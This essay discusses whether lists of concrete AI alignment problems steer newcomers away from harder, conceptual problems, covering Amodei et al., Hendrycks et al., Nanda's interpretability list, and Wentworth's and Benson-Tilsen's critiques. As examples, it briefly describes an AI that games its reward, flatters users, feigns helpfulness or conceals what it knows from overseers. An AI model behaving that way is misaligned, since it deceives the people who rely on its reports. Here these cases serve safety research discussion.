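# The Streetlight Objection to Lists of Concrete Problems in AI Alignment

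## Problem lists for new alignment researchers and the story of the lost keys

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour they can measure, but a system can score well on the measure without doing what they intended. For example, a chatbot rewarded for human approval may learn to flatter. People who want to work on alignment often begin with a published list of open research problems, and some critics think these lists lead newcomers to work on the wrong problems.

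Researchers use the word "alignment" to mean different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme, and argue that progress under one concept can be a step back under another. So anyone who compiles a list of alignment problems has already taken a view on what alignment is. Much alignment work is empirical, in which researchers train a model, or try to break one, and measure what happens. Some is conceptual, in which they look for the right question, definition or theory before there is anything to measure.

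The field has no standard degree. Many newcomers teach themselves and then apply for a mentored research fellowship such as MATS, one of the best known. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, is an example of what such programmes require. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), applicants need no particular academic credentials, but each fellow should finish with a substantive output such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Fellows have under five months to produce this, which leaves little time to work out what question to study.

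A concrete problem list lets people start work at once because its compiler has scoped the problems tightly. The tidiest entries are well-scoped problems, which have a stated question, a known method and a result that anyone in the field would recognise.

### The lost keys

Critics call such lists streetlighting, after an old joke. A policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After some minutes, the policeman asks whether this is where he dropped them. The man says he dropped them in the park but is searching here because there is light. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be.

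The joke is at least a century old. O'Toole's *Joke* (2013), a post to a linguists' mailing list, cites a version that the Boston Herald printed on 24 May 1924. In that version, a man has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue and is looking for it in Copley Square.

People draw two different morals from the story of the lost keys, and a blog post, The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), describes both. Someone who searches under the lamp is deceiving himself if he knows that his wallet is in the dark alley, but he is right to start there if he has no idea where it fell and is prepared to search the alley later. Much of the disagreement over problem lists is about which of these situations alignment researchers are in.

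### The lists of 2016 and 2021

The first list to reach a wide audience came from six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems and illustrated all of them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean.
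- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for an office free of visible mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It must tell rubbish from lost property, and it cannot keep asking people which is which.
- **Safe exploration.** It may experiment with mopping strategies, but it should never try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

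"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" addressed machine-learning researchers in a tone that suited them. Public discussion at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for each.

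Even so, parts of the list were far from well-scoped. For side effects, an obvious remedy is to penalise the robot in proportion to the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the present state of the world, *sᵢ*, and the state at the start, *s*₀. But a robot under that penalty would resist every change, including those made by other people. A better version compares the world with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box, since letting go would itself change things. The researcher still needs a definition, and finding one is conceptual work. Amodei and colleagues said that on side effects and reward hacking, where little earlier research existed, they aimed mainly to define the problem more clearly.

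Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave a longer list of problems in machine learning (ML) under four headings. Robustness covers building models that withstand attackers and highly unusual events. Monitoring covers detecting misuse and hidden abilities. Alignment, in the paper's narrower sense, covers building models that represent and safely optimise human values, which are hard to specify. Systemic safety covers using machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the four authors, had also worked on the 2016 list, and the intended reader had hardly changed. Hendrycks and colleagues limited the part on systemic safety to empirical machine-learning work because they expected most readers to be technical researchers in that field.

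Hendrycks and colleagues also gave a warning similar to the streetlight objection. Most research on attacks against image classifiers assumed that an attacker could alter a picture only within a small, fixed mathematical limit. This assumption makes for clean experiments, but real attackers have no reason to stay within the limit. Malware, for example, need not resemble anything harmless as long as it gets past the detector. Hendrycks and colleagues granted that simplified problems help drive progress, but said researchers should avoid settling too heavily on any one simplification.

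### Neel Nanda's two hundred problems

In December 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, began publishing "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a series of online posts that, unlike those two papers, was a beginner's guide.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations a neural network performs internally. Training produces these computations without anyone writing them down. It adjusts the network's weights, a vast collection of numbers, until the outputs are right, and the computations are encoded somewhere in those numbers. Interpretability matters for alignment because a helpful model and one that only pretends to be helpful may give identical answers, and telling them apart may require looking at how each model arrives at its answers.

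Nanda wrote mainly for people new to the field who wanted to know where to start. The series has nine categories, from toy language models to image recognition, each with a motivation, tips, resources and a list of problems. Nanda rated each problem's difficulty and called the ratings, especially the time estimates, rough guesses.

| Rating | Nanda's description | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | A good problem for a beginner | A few days to two weeks, after some preparation |
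| B | Approachable for a beginner, but a substantial project | At least several weeks |
| C | Harder or fuzzier, and not advisable for someone just starting out | Easily a two- to three-month internship |
| D | Exciting and ambitious, but only a rough idea | No estimate; the researcher must first scope and plan the project |

Problems lower on the scale are vaguer as well as harder, and D problems are not well-scoped at all. Nanda separately starred the problems he found exciting.

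The sorting problem is among the easiest on the list. *Interpreting Algorithmic Problems*, an online index to one of the nine categories, lists it first among the beginner problems. The newcomer trains a tiny network on strings that each contain four numbers in any order, followed by the same four from smallest to largest. Once the network has learned to sort, the newcomer tries to work out from its weights what procedure it uses. This is manageable because the correct output is always known, the network is small, and Nanda had already published a worked example of the same kind. In that example, a one-layer network had learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nanda's analysis showed that the network turned the numbers into waves of particular frequencies, combined them with trigonometric identities and turned the result back into a number. Another beginner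 problem is to do the same analysis for modular subtraction.

One hard problem, rated C, concerns Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Researchers had trained a network to predict legal moves from written records of random games. The training data included no boards, yet the researchers could read off the position of the discs by training small classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. When they altered this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered one. Nanda's problem is to explain how the network computes the board from a string of moves and how it gets from the board to the next move. The tips suggest using a much smaller network than the original, which had eight layers, and trying the simplest type of probe first. The problem has a clear target and some tools exist, but there is no set procedure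 to follow.

Nanda expected toy tasks such as sorting to be much easier to interpret than real language models, but also less useful. This category excited Nanda less than some others, though it was a good place to practise. In a disclaimer at the start of the series, the best-known problem list for beginners, Nanda explained that it was for people entering the field and so focused on problems where it would be easiest to make progress. It left out many impactful but less concrete directions, and Nanda invited people with research experience to write in for more nuanced advice.

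One less concrete problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. The problem is how to get an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the evidence that people see. For example, an AI might guard a room while its owners judge its work by a camera feed. If a thief hangs a photograph of the undisturbed room in front of the lens, the owners see nothing wrong, although the AI may well have detected the theft. Simply rewarding truthful reports won't solve this, because the people giving the rewards would check the reports against the photograph.

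A beginner with two weeks to spare can't do much with that, and so far it is hard to hand to an AI agent either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to mitigate ten failures with public benchmarks, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because success is measurable, and they named ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. Problems that suited newcomers because they were easy to state and score now suit AI agents for the same reason.

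### How the list aged, and what followed it

In mid-2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a new set of project ideas. The team said Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field, but it was by then more than a year and a half old, and many of its ideas lagged behind current research. Nanda agreed in the comments and took up a suggestion to put a warning on the original. In the note, dated 19 July 2024, Nanda described the series as fairly out of date and stopped recommending it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. Nanda gave the example that it lacked sparse autoencoders, which use a second network to break a model's activity into many separate features, ideally each with a meaning that a person can name. The list was out of date because the field had changed, and nothing in the note suggests that Nanda regretted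 picking tractable problems.

Later lists are mostly written for people who already do research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest in the same subfield, with 29 authors including Nanda. It reviews the frontier and the problems that the field might benefit from prioritising, and calls for conceptual as well as practical improvements to the field's methods. Sharkey and colleagues came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and a range of universities, so their priorities carry some weight as a collective view. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is for AI researchers who care about catastrophic risk but can't tell what work today would help the developers of future systems. The company's staff describe it as a "tasting menu". One of its questions is whether models know things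 that they do not report when asked, which is the worry behind ELK. The staff concede that many of their questions about model alignment are vague or ill-defined.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wrote for a different reader. The Alignment Project, a fund it launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropists, sorted its research agenda by academic discipline so that a complexity theorist or an economist could go straight to the relevant page. It deliberately favoured areas that its staff thought the AI safety community underrated. Its *Learning Theory* page lists "established subproblems", such as why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others in training. A second heading covers questions on which the staff knew of no prior work, such as whether anybody can define a measurable statistic that reveals a goal the model is hiding.

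By 2026 there were enough lists that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* was largely a list of lists. It has about 800 links and is meant partly to help new researchers get oriented. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

### Exercises, agendas and signals to funders

People use these lists in different ways, and the streetlight objection bears differently on each.

Nanda's A problems are training exercises. Hardly anyone needs to know how a network sorts four numbers, and Nanda told beginners that a project which flops but leaves them with skills and experience is still a big win. That the answers don't matter is therefore a weak criticism. A critic has to argue that the exercises teach the wrong habits, or that people never move on from them. The list's age also matters little for training, since sorting is as good practice in 2026 as it was in 2022. Nanda's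 2024 note does count against using the list as a guide to what is worth finding out.

Omissions matter in that second use, as a research agenda. If a field takes its questions from a list, a bottleneck problem (one that must be solved regardless of what else is) may get no attention because it was too vague to include. The 2016 paper did become an agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes it as the work that turned philosophical worries about superintelligence into a technical programme, from which later approaches such as interpretability emerged. This description probably gives the 2016 paper too much credit, because interpretability is not among its five problems, but it shows how later researchers read the paper.

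Funders also learn from lists what counts as alignment work, and a newcomer whose project matches a familiar entry is easier for funders, mentors and employers to judge. Increasingly, funders write the lists themselves. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) pairs a set of research directions with up to $50,000 in credits on the company's training service, and describes the set as "non-exhaustive on purpose". The Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Sums this large give applicants good reason to shape their proposals to the published text, which can mislead them. The Alignment Project's staff warned that some areas had more detailed entries mainly because their own teams and collaborators had worked on them, and that the detail did not indicate importance.

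Funders' lists need not favour easy problems, though. The Alignment Project also invited proposals outside its agenda. OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million in February 2026 and stressed that it wanted outside teams to explore conceptual and "blue-sky" ideas, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Applicants could therefore submit vague but important questions, at least in that round. Applications have since closed, and the fund's staff think a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

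## The objection: lists steer newcomers to lesser problems and teach them to avoid harder ones

Critics of problem lists say that the lists send newcomers to problems that matter less, and that working on these problems makes people worse at the ones that matter more. Either claim could be true without the other, so it helps to state the premises of each separately.

The steering argument:

1. People who compile lists choose problems they can scope tightly, and on those problems a beginner can get visible results within months.
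2. Nobody yet knows how to scope some of the bottleneck problems.
3. Newcomers tend to start from lists, and funders, mentors and employers tend to keep the newcomers who have something to show.
4. So researchers gather on listed problems whether or not those matter most, and bottleneck problems get too little work.

The training argument:

1. Researchers form lasting habits on the first problems they work on.
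2. On a well-scoped problem somebody else has already found the question, so a beginner gets no practice at finding one and learns to expect a method from the start.
3. A researcher's colleagues, reputation and beliefs then grow up around these habits and make them hard to drop.
4. So people who begin on lists keep avoiding conceptual work, even once they are free to choose it.

Steering could happen in a field where nobody ever changes their mind. The training argument requires that people change.

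Both arguments draw heavily on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 post in which John Wentworth, an independent researcher, claimed that most people in AI safety work on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks. He took that claim as given, referred doubters to earlier posts and tried to explain how the situation came about. His explanation concerns the field as a whole, so applying it to lists is an inference. It also fits lists imperfectly, because the hard problem in his examples, ELK, was itself a published problem. A newcomer could find ELK as easily as anything on Nanda's list, but couldn't find a way to start on it. If Wentworth is right, the deciding factor is whether a beginner can get visible results on a problem, and lists are relevant only because they mostly collect problems that meet that condition.

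### Alice, Bob and who gets renewed

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who stays and who leaves. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a programme such as MATS or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she can't make progress on it and moves into technical governance. (Alternatively, she might have burned out or lost her funding for lack of results.) Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. He gets some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep supporting him. Wentworth doesn't think Bob has made progress on any likely bottleneck, but Bob's results are easy to see even though it is very hard to measure how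 much he has helped humanity survive.

Everyone in this story could be acting reasonably. Alice is right to stop, and a funder who can't tell which vague project will succeed has some reason to prefer Bob.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers start, 50 on listed problems and 50 on problems too vague to list. After one round of funding, 60% of those on listed problems have visible results, against 5% of the others, and funders renew only the people with results. That leaves 30 people on listed problems and, on average, 2.5 on the rest, so about 92% of those remaining work on listed problems. This imbalance comes entirely from the 12-to-1 ratio between the success rates, regardless of how important the problems are. A second round at the same rates would raise the imbalance to 144 to 1. In practice it would probably grow more slowly, since someone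 who has managed one result on a vague problem is likely to be better than most at getting another.

Changing the starting split, with the same invented success rates, gives an idea of how much a list could contribute:

| Start on listed / vague problems | Renewed on listed problems | Renewed on vague problems | Listed share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 30 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 80 / 20 | 48 | 1 | 98% |
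| 20 / 80 | 12 | 4 | 75% |

If a popular list moved the starting split between listed and vague problems from 50/50 to 80/20, the share of survivors working on listed problems would rise only a little, but the number working on vague ones would fall from 2.5 to 1. Getting rid of lists wouldn't undo the effect, because even if four in five newcomers began on vague problems, three-quarters of the survivors would be working on listed ones.

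The renewal rule makes a bigger difference. If funders also renewed half of the people without results, whichever kind of problem they had worked on, a group that started evenly split would end up with 40 people on listed problems and about 26 on the others. The listed share would be 60% instead of 92%. On these numbers, critics have more reason to object to how funders judge beginners than to the lists.

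Nobody in the debate offers real figures on this, but several people have described the pressure. One junior researcher replied to Wentworth that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to grind out papers for longer than they should. Short-term grants, which required visible progress, had delayed this researcher's own decision to stop. Another commenter had repeatedly worked on the hard version of the problem for months, isolated and unfunded, and had burned out each time. A defender of MATS, who rejected much of the criticism of the programme, agreed that fellows ideally shouldn't have to write highly competitive grant applications so early in their careers. These people chose to reply to a post about bad incentives, so their accounts show that the pressure exists but not how common it is. The short deadlines of fellowships such as OpenAI's also suggest that it exists.

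Even a strong selection effect might not be a disaster. Wentworth noted that under this model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, and some of his critics think tractability is a good reason to choose a problem. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, also objected in the comments that most work in any field is poor, and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted that, but said that in alignment the *most popular* work was poor. Gao answered that AI research had itself been like this. Researchers had long looked down on simply making models bigger, and many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, yet the approach worked. If Gao is right, the important question in the example is whether the 2.5 people still working on vague problems are enough.

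Wentworth thought a similar filter could act on ideas. He imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build very capable AI but also needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker's view implies that racing is incompatible with safety, while another's can be stretched to allow it. The company adopts the second view, and the version that spreads among its staff is more favorable to racing than the original. The story is about companies' incentives, which one of the post's harshest reviewers agreed are real. It has little to do with beginners' lists unless a company writes the list.

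### Carol and the blank wall

Wentworth thinks individual newcomers also drift towards easy problems, so selection is only part of his explanation. His example is Carol, who starts reading about ELK and notices how much trouble tampering causes, as with the photograph in front of the camera. Tampering also rules out trial and error, because researchers can't see which trials failed. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate feedback from the sensors. According to Wentworth, this is the first time she has thought about the real core of ELK. Within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to begin, and she turns back by reflex to something easier, which Wentworth calls flinching away.

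Reasons come afterwards, and Wentworth lists four common variants:

- Carol adds an assumption that simplifies the problem and says that without it the problem is impossible.
- She says that she isn't trying to solve the whole problem, but that the easier version will hopefully be useful progress at the margin.
- She says that her work is meant for near-term AI, which will hopefully solve the harder problems.
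- She doesn't think about whether the easier problems help at all. The people around her act as if her work is useful, and that is enough. Wentworth considers this the most common case.

But someone who had thought hard about ELK might also give any of the first three reasons, and might be right. Wentworth says the details hardly matter, because a person who is flinching will always find another reason when argued out of the last one.

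Carol's example also supports the training argument less than it first appears to. She flinches before she has done any easy work, so easy work can't have taught her to flinch. Wentworth mainly blames recruitment, because he thinks most newcomers lack the technical background to see how to start on the hard problems. On that account, a list gives Carol somewhere to retreat to, which may be bad but is a less serious criticism than that lists teach people to retreat.

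Wentworth illustrates the habit of adding a convenient assumption with a workshop built on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. Players normally solve it by experimenting. Raemon (2024), in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, describes asking three fairly young alignment researchers to write out a complete plan for a level before making a move, with a probability for each step. Each researcher decided that the level was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. When it proved false, they picked a new assumption, said 70% again, and were wrong again. The researchers made nine such predictions in total, one of them at 60%, and all nine were wrong. If those probabilities had been right and the attempts independent, all nine would fail less than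 once in 30,000 times.

A later group, which mixed younger and more experienced people, did better. One participant found the right plan on the first try. Another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of their chance of success. A third estimated about a 50% chance for each of three attempts and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were.

The workshop is good evidence that clever people can convince themselves of an assumption when they see no other way forward. It isn't evidence of flinching in Carol's sense, because all three kept working on the hard level instead of switching to an easier one, though they misjudged their chances. The workshop also didn't compare people who had trained on problem lists with people who hadn't. Raemon listed other differences between puzzles and research: designers make puzzles solvable and deliberately counterintuitive, and the player gets clear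 feedback at the end.

A different passage in Raemon's report comes closer to streetlighting. Levels in the game often have parts that are easy to move, and moving them feels like progress even though they have nothing to do with winning. Starting from the goal and working backwards is often faster. Similarly, Raemon tried several approaches to a physics puzzle and built models and estimates, all of which felt productive, but got the answer wrong. The worry about beginners is much the same, because someone who has only a feeling of progress to go by can't tell whether they are working on the right thing. Raemon applied this to theorists as well as to people who experiment on current models, because neither group has direct evidence that its results will carry over to superintelligent AI.

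The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob thought the more obvious lesson of exercises of this kind was that people should avoid, if at all possible, having to solve complicated puzzles in one attempt. Vaintrob disagreed with those who had concluded that alignment researchers should practise doing so. On that reading, the workshop supports working on small problems with quick feedback. Critics would answer that people may not have the choice in alignment, because the first serious mistake with a powerful enough AI could leave no chance to try again.

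### Deference, and problems that nobody has listed

The training argument needs an explanation of how a first project could shape a career, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen comes closest to giving one. In 2024 he wrote that all newcomers should know that mainstream alignment research is inevitably streetlighting, even though it is more tractable and offers more feedback, money and company. When a physics student wondered about applying to MATS, he warned that the programme would use up motivation that could go into real research. He also thought it would surround the student with people who would push towards streetlighting, during the fellowship and afterwards. Another commenter disagreed, saying that a fellow could use the time to argue with others about what matters and then drop the project if it was useless. Much of the training argument depends on how easily people can drop a project once they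 have started it.

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, considers it normal and necessary for newcomers to defer to others on many important questions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) But he says they often go for years without questioning an assumption when doing so would change what they wanted to work on, and by then they are "too stuck into a research life" based on it. A newcomer who takes a problem from a list has deferred to its compiler on what the problems are, which is one of the most important questions.

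He also argues that compilers would leave out the most important problems because these tend to be illegible. Funders, mentors and potential collaborators can't easily recognise them, so people who work on them get less support. He says newcomers shouldn't expect to find these problems by reading, since the field has failed even to state them properly: "There's no list." This is a more radical view than Wentworth's, which implies that a compiler could improve a list by adding more problems like ELK. If Benson-Tilsen is right, no compiler could write a good list at present, because nobody has properly stated the problems that belong on it.

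Benson-Tilsen's criticism also covers conceptual work. He complains about people who ask what alignment even is because that is the easiest assumption to question, and who avoid learning what others in the field are trying to tell them. So beginners can streetlight in philosophy too, where a problem can be vague without being important.

He has some standing, having spent about a decade on the hard problem, part of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. But he says he offers the advice without evidence or justification. In the comments he guessed that people who take a job and try to do independent alignment research on the side usually end up adopting the opinions that go with the job, though he called this speculation. He also thought that people who set out to solve the hard problem usually give up fairly quickly, because they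 make no progress and more or less know it. Those people sound like Alice. They looked at the problem, judged their chances and left, which fits the selection model well and doesn't require a flinch.

A shortage of researchers may also explain some of what Benson-Tilsen sees. He complained in the 2024 discussion that when people set out to study the hard questions by experiment, they end up doing something else. Another participant pointed out that perhaps 100 to 1,000 people in the world worked on interpretability as their day job. With so many possible questions, so few people may not have got to the ones Benson-Tilsen cared about.

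### Plans that miss the hard parts

The objection has little force unless the neglected problems are more important. Nate Soares (2022), also of MIRI, made the fullest case that they are in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. He was worried about what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, but people became clever enough to invent birth control.

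Soares went through about a dozen proposals and asked whether each one engages with this problem at all. One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful. He replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI directed at *any* goal through the turn, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible, and truth is much harder to specify than diamond. Another proposal, ELK, as Soares understood it, is to train a second system alongside the AI that can report what the AI knows. He expected the second system to stop understanding the AI just as the AI starts inventing its own concepts. If the second system does keep up, he argued, it has become dangerously capable too and also needs to be aligned.

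So Soares counts Wentworth's standard example of a hard problem among the plans that assume the hard problem away. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, another critic pointed out that lists of the core problems differ from one theorist to the next, and concluded that most people's view of the problem must be wrong. The steering argument requires only that *some* bottleneck is missing from the lists, but anyone who wants to act on it has to identify that bottleneck, and the critics disagree about what it is.

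Soares complained that most newcomers took up research that would barely touch the hard problems even if it succeeded. Many, he thought, studied some local feature of current systems and called it alignment, and very few attempted the hard problems. He called the danger "death by problem not assailed". He said that he admired the people involved, that his dialogues with them were partly imaginary and that he had probably misunderstood some of their plans. He was a little surprised by how many research directions did touch on the hard problems. The survey is from 2022 and the field has changed a great deal since, so its head counts are weak evidence about newcomers now. Its argument also depends on the sharp left turn, so readers who expect an AI's alignment to keep pace with its abilities have much less reason to think that the field is neglecting the hard problems.

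Both Soares and Wentworth partly exempt interpretability, which is the subject of the best-known beginners' list. Soares wanted more of it. He complained that researchers were aiming at lower targets than the deep understanding he thought necessary, but he would have counted an ambitious attempt as real work on the central problem. Wentworth wrote in the comments that interpretability was much closer to his idea of a field without streetlighting. He thought most of the work was bad there too, but that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. Neither was talking about toy sorting networks. Still, it is hard to use them as witnesses against Nanda's list for sending people into the wrong subfield. (Benson-Tilsen would make no such exception.)

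Soares's charge includes an older worry that simplified problems make alignment look easier than it is. In an online exchange about turning AI safety into concrete subproblems for academics, one participant objected that posing problems that were too watered down would only mislead people. The proposer replied that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, and that the skill is in knowing where to stop simplifying. The objector doubted that anyone could do this usefully in such a young field, and suggested that whoever managed it might already have solved the hardest part.

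Soares gives an example of how the misunderstanding could arise. If training a language model to answer moral questions counts as alignment, then alignment is about as easy as training it to explain jokes, and people who do that work may convince themselves that the whole problem is easy. He quotes his colleague Rob Bensinger, who argued that getting image classifiers to behave cautiously is a different problem from aligning AGI, just as building a safe lift is different from building a safe bridge, and that calling both "alignment" gives a false sense of progress. Someone compiling a list can guard against this by saying what an exercise leaves out, as Nanda did to some extent for toy tasks. The risk is greater for outsiders, such as funders or company executives, who see that researchers have solved a listed problem but never read the caveats.

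### The argument over whether people flinch

Zach Stein-Perlman, who also works on AI safety, asked under Wentworth's post whether flinching actually happens. He thought people got credit for pointing out an important new difficulty, so even a cynic should expect Carol to write hers up. Benson-Tilsen replied that it absolutely happens. Five years earlier, he said, people would admit almost explicitly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends, so they would work on something else and see if they could get funding for it. But the people he describes were consciously responding to bad incentives, which is different from a reflex that people hide from themselves. Stein-Perlman agreed that people sometimes choose problems largely because they are tractable, but he remained unconvinced that they were flinching or being dishonest.

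Benson-Tilsen then suggested that over 90% of the money meant for preventing an AI catastrophe goes to people who don't seriously claim that their research would plausibly help, though he added that the figure needed a citation. Stein-Perlman had nearly the opposite impression. Almost all the alignment researchers he knew claimed to be working on the big problem, he said, and about 90% of them were doing work that looked good by that standard. He named three organisations close to him, Redwood, METR and ARC, and thought researchers he didn't know were probably worse, but not by much.

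These are both impressions, one about money and the other about people. Stein-Perlman's is also about the wrong people for this purpose, because the newcomers who use problem lists are mostly in academia or around MATS, or trying to get there, and he said that things might be very different in those places. Another commenter, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years, said that the vast majority were doing tractable, legible or comfortable things. The same commenter thought that even in a healthy field most people wouldn't be contributing yet, because newcomers take time to become useful.

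Stein-Perlman's better argument was that if Wentworth were right, Wentworth should be able to convince Stein-Perlman's friends that the research agendas they liked were doomed. Stein-Perlman was pretty sure that Wentworth couldn't. Flinching might explain why people won't accept that their own work is useless, but it would be surprising if they also flinched from valid arguments about every other kind of useless work.

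Benson-Tilsen and Wentworth gave different answers. Benson-Tilsen thought that a flinch distorts a person's view of much more than their own project. He imagined someone attached to the idea of keeping an AI locked in a box. To protect the idea, this person refuses to believe that an AI could become vastly more capable than people, and so also misses the flaw in the plan to release AI gradually and recall it if it misbehaves. Wentworth described a milder effect. When he explained to people why their research couldn't solve alignment, they usually didn't deny it, but said that the research was valuable anyway, as part of a bigger solution or a step towards something better. He thought they were protecting the belief that their work had high value.

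But scientists also commonly describe normal science as "a step towards something better", and Benson-Tilsen half conceded the point. He agreed that streetlighting by many people together is a fairly good way to run a large, immature science, and he thought the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems that way. But he expected it to take far too long, given how soon AGI might arrive and how little anyone understands about minds. He and his opponents therefore disagree much less than the word "streetlighting" suggests. They disagree about how much time is left and whether small steps lead to the hard problems soon enough.

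Another commenter thought the discussion of flinching overlooked a simpler failing, which was that many people, including some very capable ones, had never thought hard about what it would take for superintelligent AI to go well. This is close to Wentworth's fourth variant, without the psychological explanation. If that is the usual failing, a list that explained how each problem bears on the final goal might help more than it hurt.

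Users of the forum LessWrong later reviewed its posts from 2024, and their verdicts on Wentworth's were mixed. One reviewer dismissed it as "armchair psychologizing" about the mental failings of people who disagree with him. Another called it harmful on balance, said it was wrong about the background of MATS fellows and thought that 80% of it was one researcher complaining that others had different taste. A third found the flinching model insightful, but doubted that researchers have to aim directly at the hard problem, since they can also do great work by following a well-developed curiosity. The first reviewer's criticism is fair to the flinching model, and Wentworth had apologised in advance for speculating about what goes on in other people's heads, but it doesn't apply to the selection model, which doesn't depend on claims about anyone's mind.

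### What would count against the flinching model

As Wentworth states it, the model is hard to test by talking to people, because any reason Carol gives for leaving ELK counts as a rationalisation, and she will find another if someone refutes it. With Benson-Tilsen's addition, her opinion of other people's work doesn't count as evidence either. The model therefore needs to be tested on something other than her explanations.

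One possible test is timing, since the flinch is supposed to happen in the first few seconds, before any real attempt. Someone could ask newcomers to think aloud about ELK and see whether they turn away on meeting the core difficulty or stay with it. One commenter who teaches people to think said he sometimes tries to bring on this moment on purpose. His students fall silent, and he believes this is when they start doing real mental work. If most newcomers responded like that, the model would be wrong about them. It would also count against the model if people who had left a hard problem could accurately describe what made it hard and say what would bring them back, because, like Alice, they would have looked properly before leaving.

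A funder could test whether flinching or selection is the main cause by supporting a group of newcomers for two or three years without demanding results. If selection is the main cause, many more of them should still be working on vague problems at the end than under ordinary grants. If flinching is, the money should make little difference, because nobody was forcing Carol to turn back.

The training argument needs a different test, since flinching from hard problems could be common for reasons unrelated to lists. The cleanest test would randomly assign similar beginners to either a well-scoped problem or an open one, then let them all choose a project freely a year later. If lists teach avoidance, those who began on the well-scoped problem should choose conceptual work less often than the others. None of the critics cites a trial like this.

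## The first reply: concrete problems build research skill

According to the training argument, well-scoped problems give beginners bad habits. But Neel Nanda worries that beginners can't do research yet and won't learn to without something concrete to work on. He leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 junior researchers.

### Nanda's case for starting small

In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda argued that a concrete question gives learners a goal, and that trying to reach it shows them what they don't know. For example, someone trying to work out how a small network sorts numbers may find that they can't understand its weights without more linear algebra, and then learn the parts they need. Nanda also thought that much of the skill in interpretability is practical intuition, which people build by experimenting on models and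 quickly seeing what happens. Even if the project fails, the learner can use these skills on something more ambitious.

He was arguing against two beliefs he often saw in newcomers. Some thought they had to master the field before trying any research. Others expected research to be easy, and when they got stuck, they decided they weren't suited to it.

Nanda (2025), in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, turned this advice into a timetable. Nanda recommends that newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. A typical project repeats a published result and extends it a little. For example, researchers had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request, and a beginner can check whether this also holds in a newer model. After each project, the beginner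 should spend at least an hour reviewing what went wrong. Later projects run in sprints of one or two weeks, and the researcher drops each one after a sprint unless it looks very promising.

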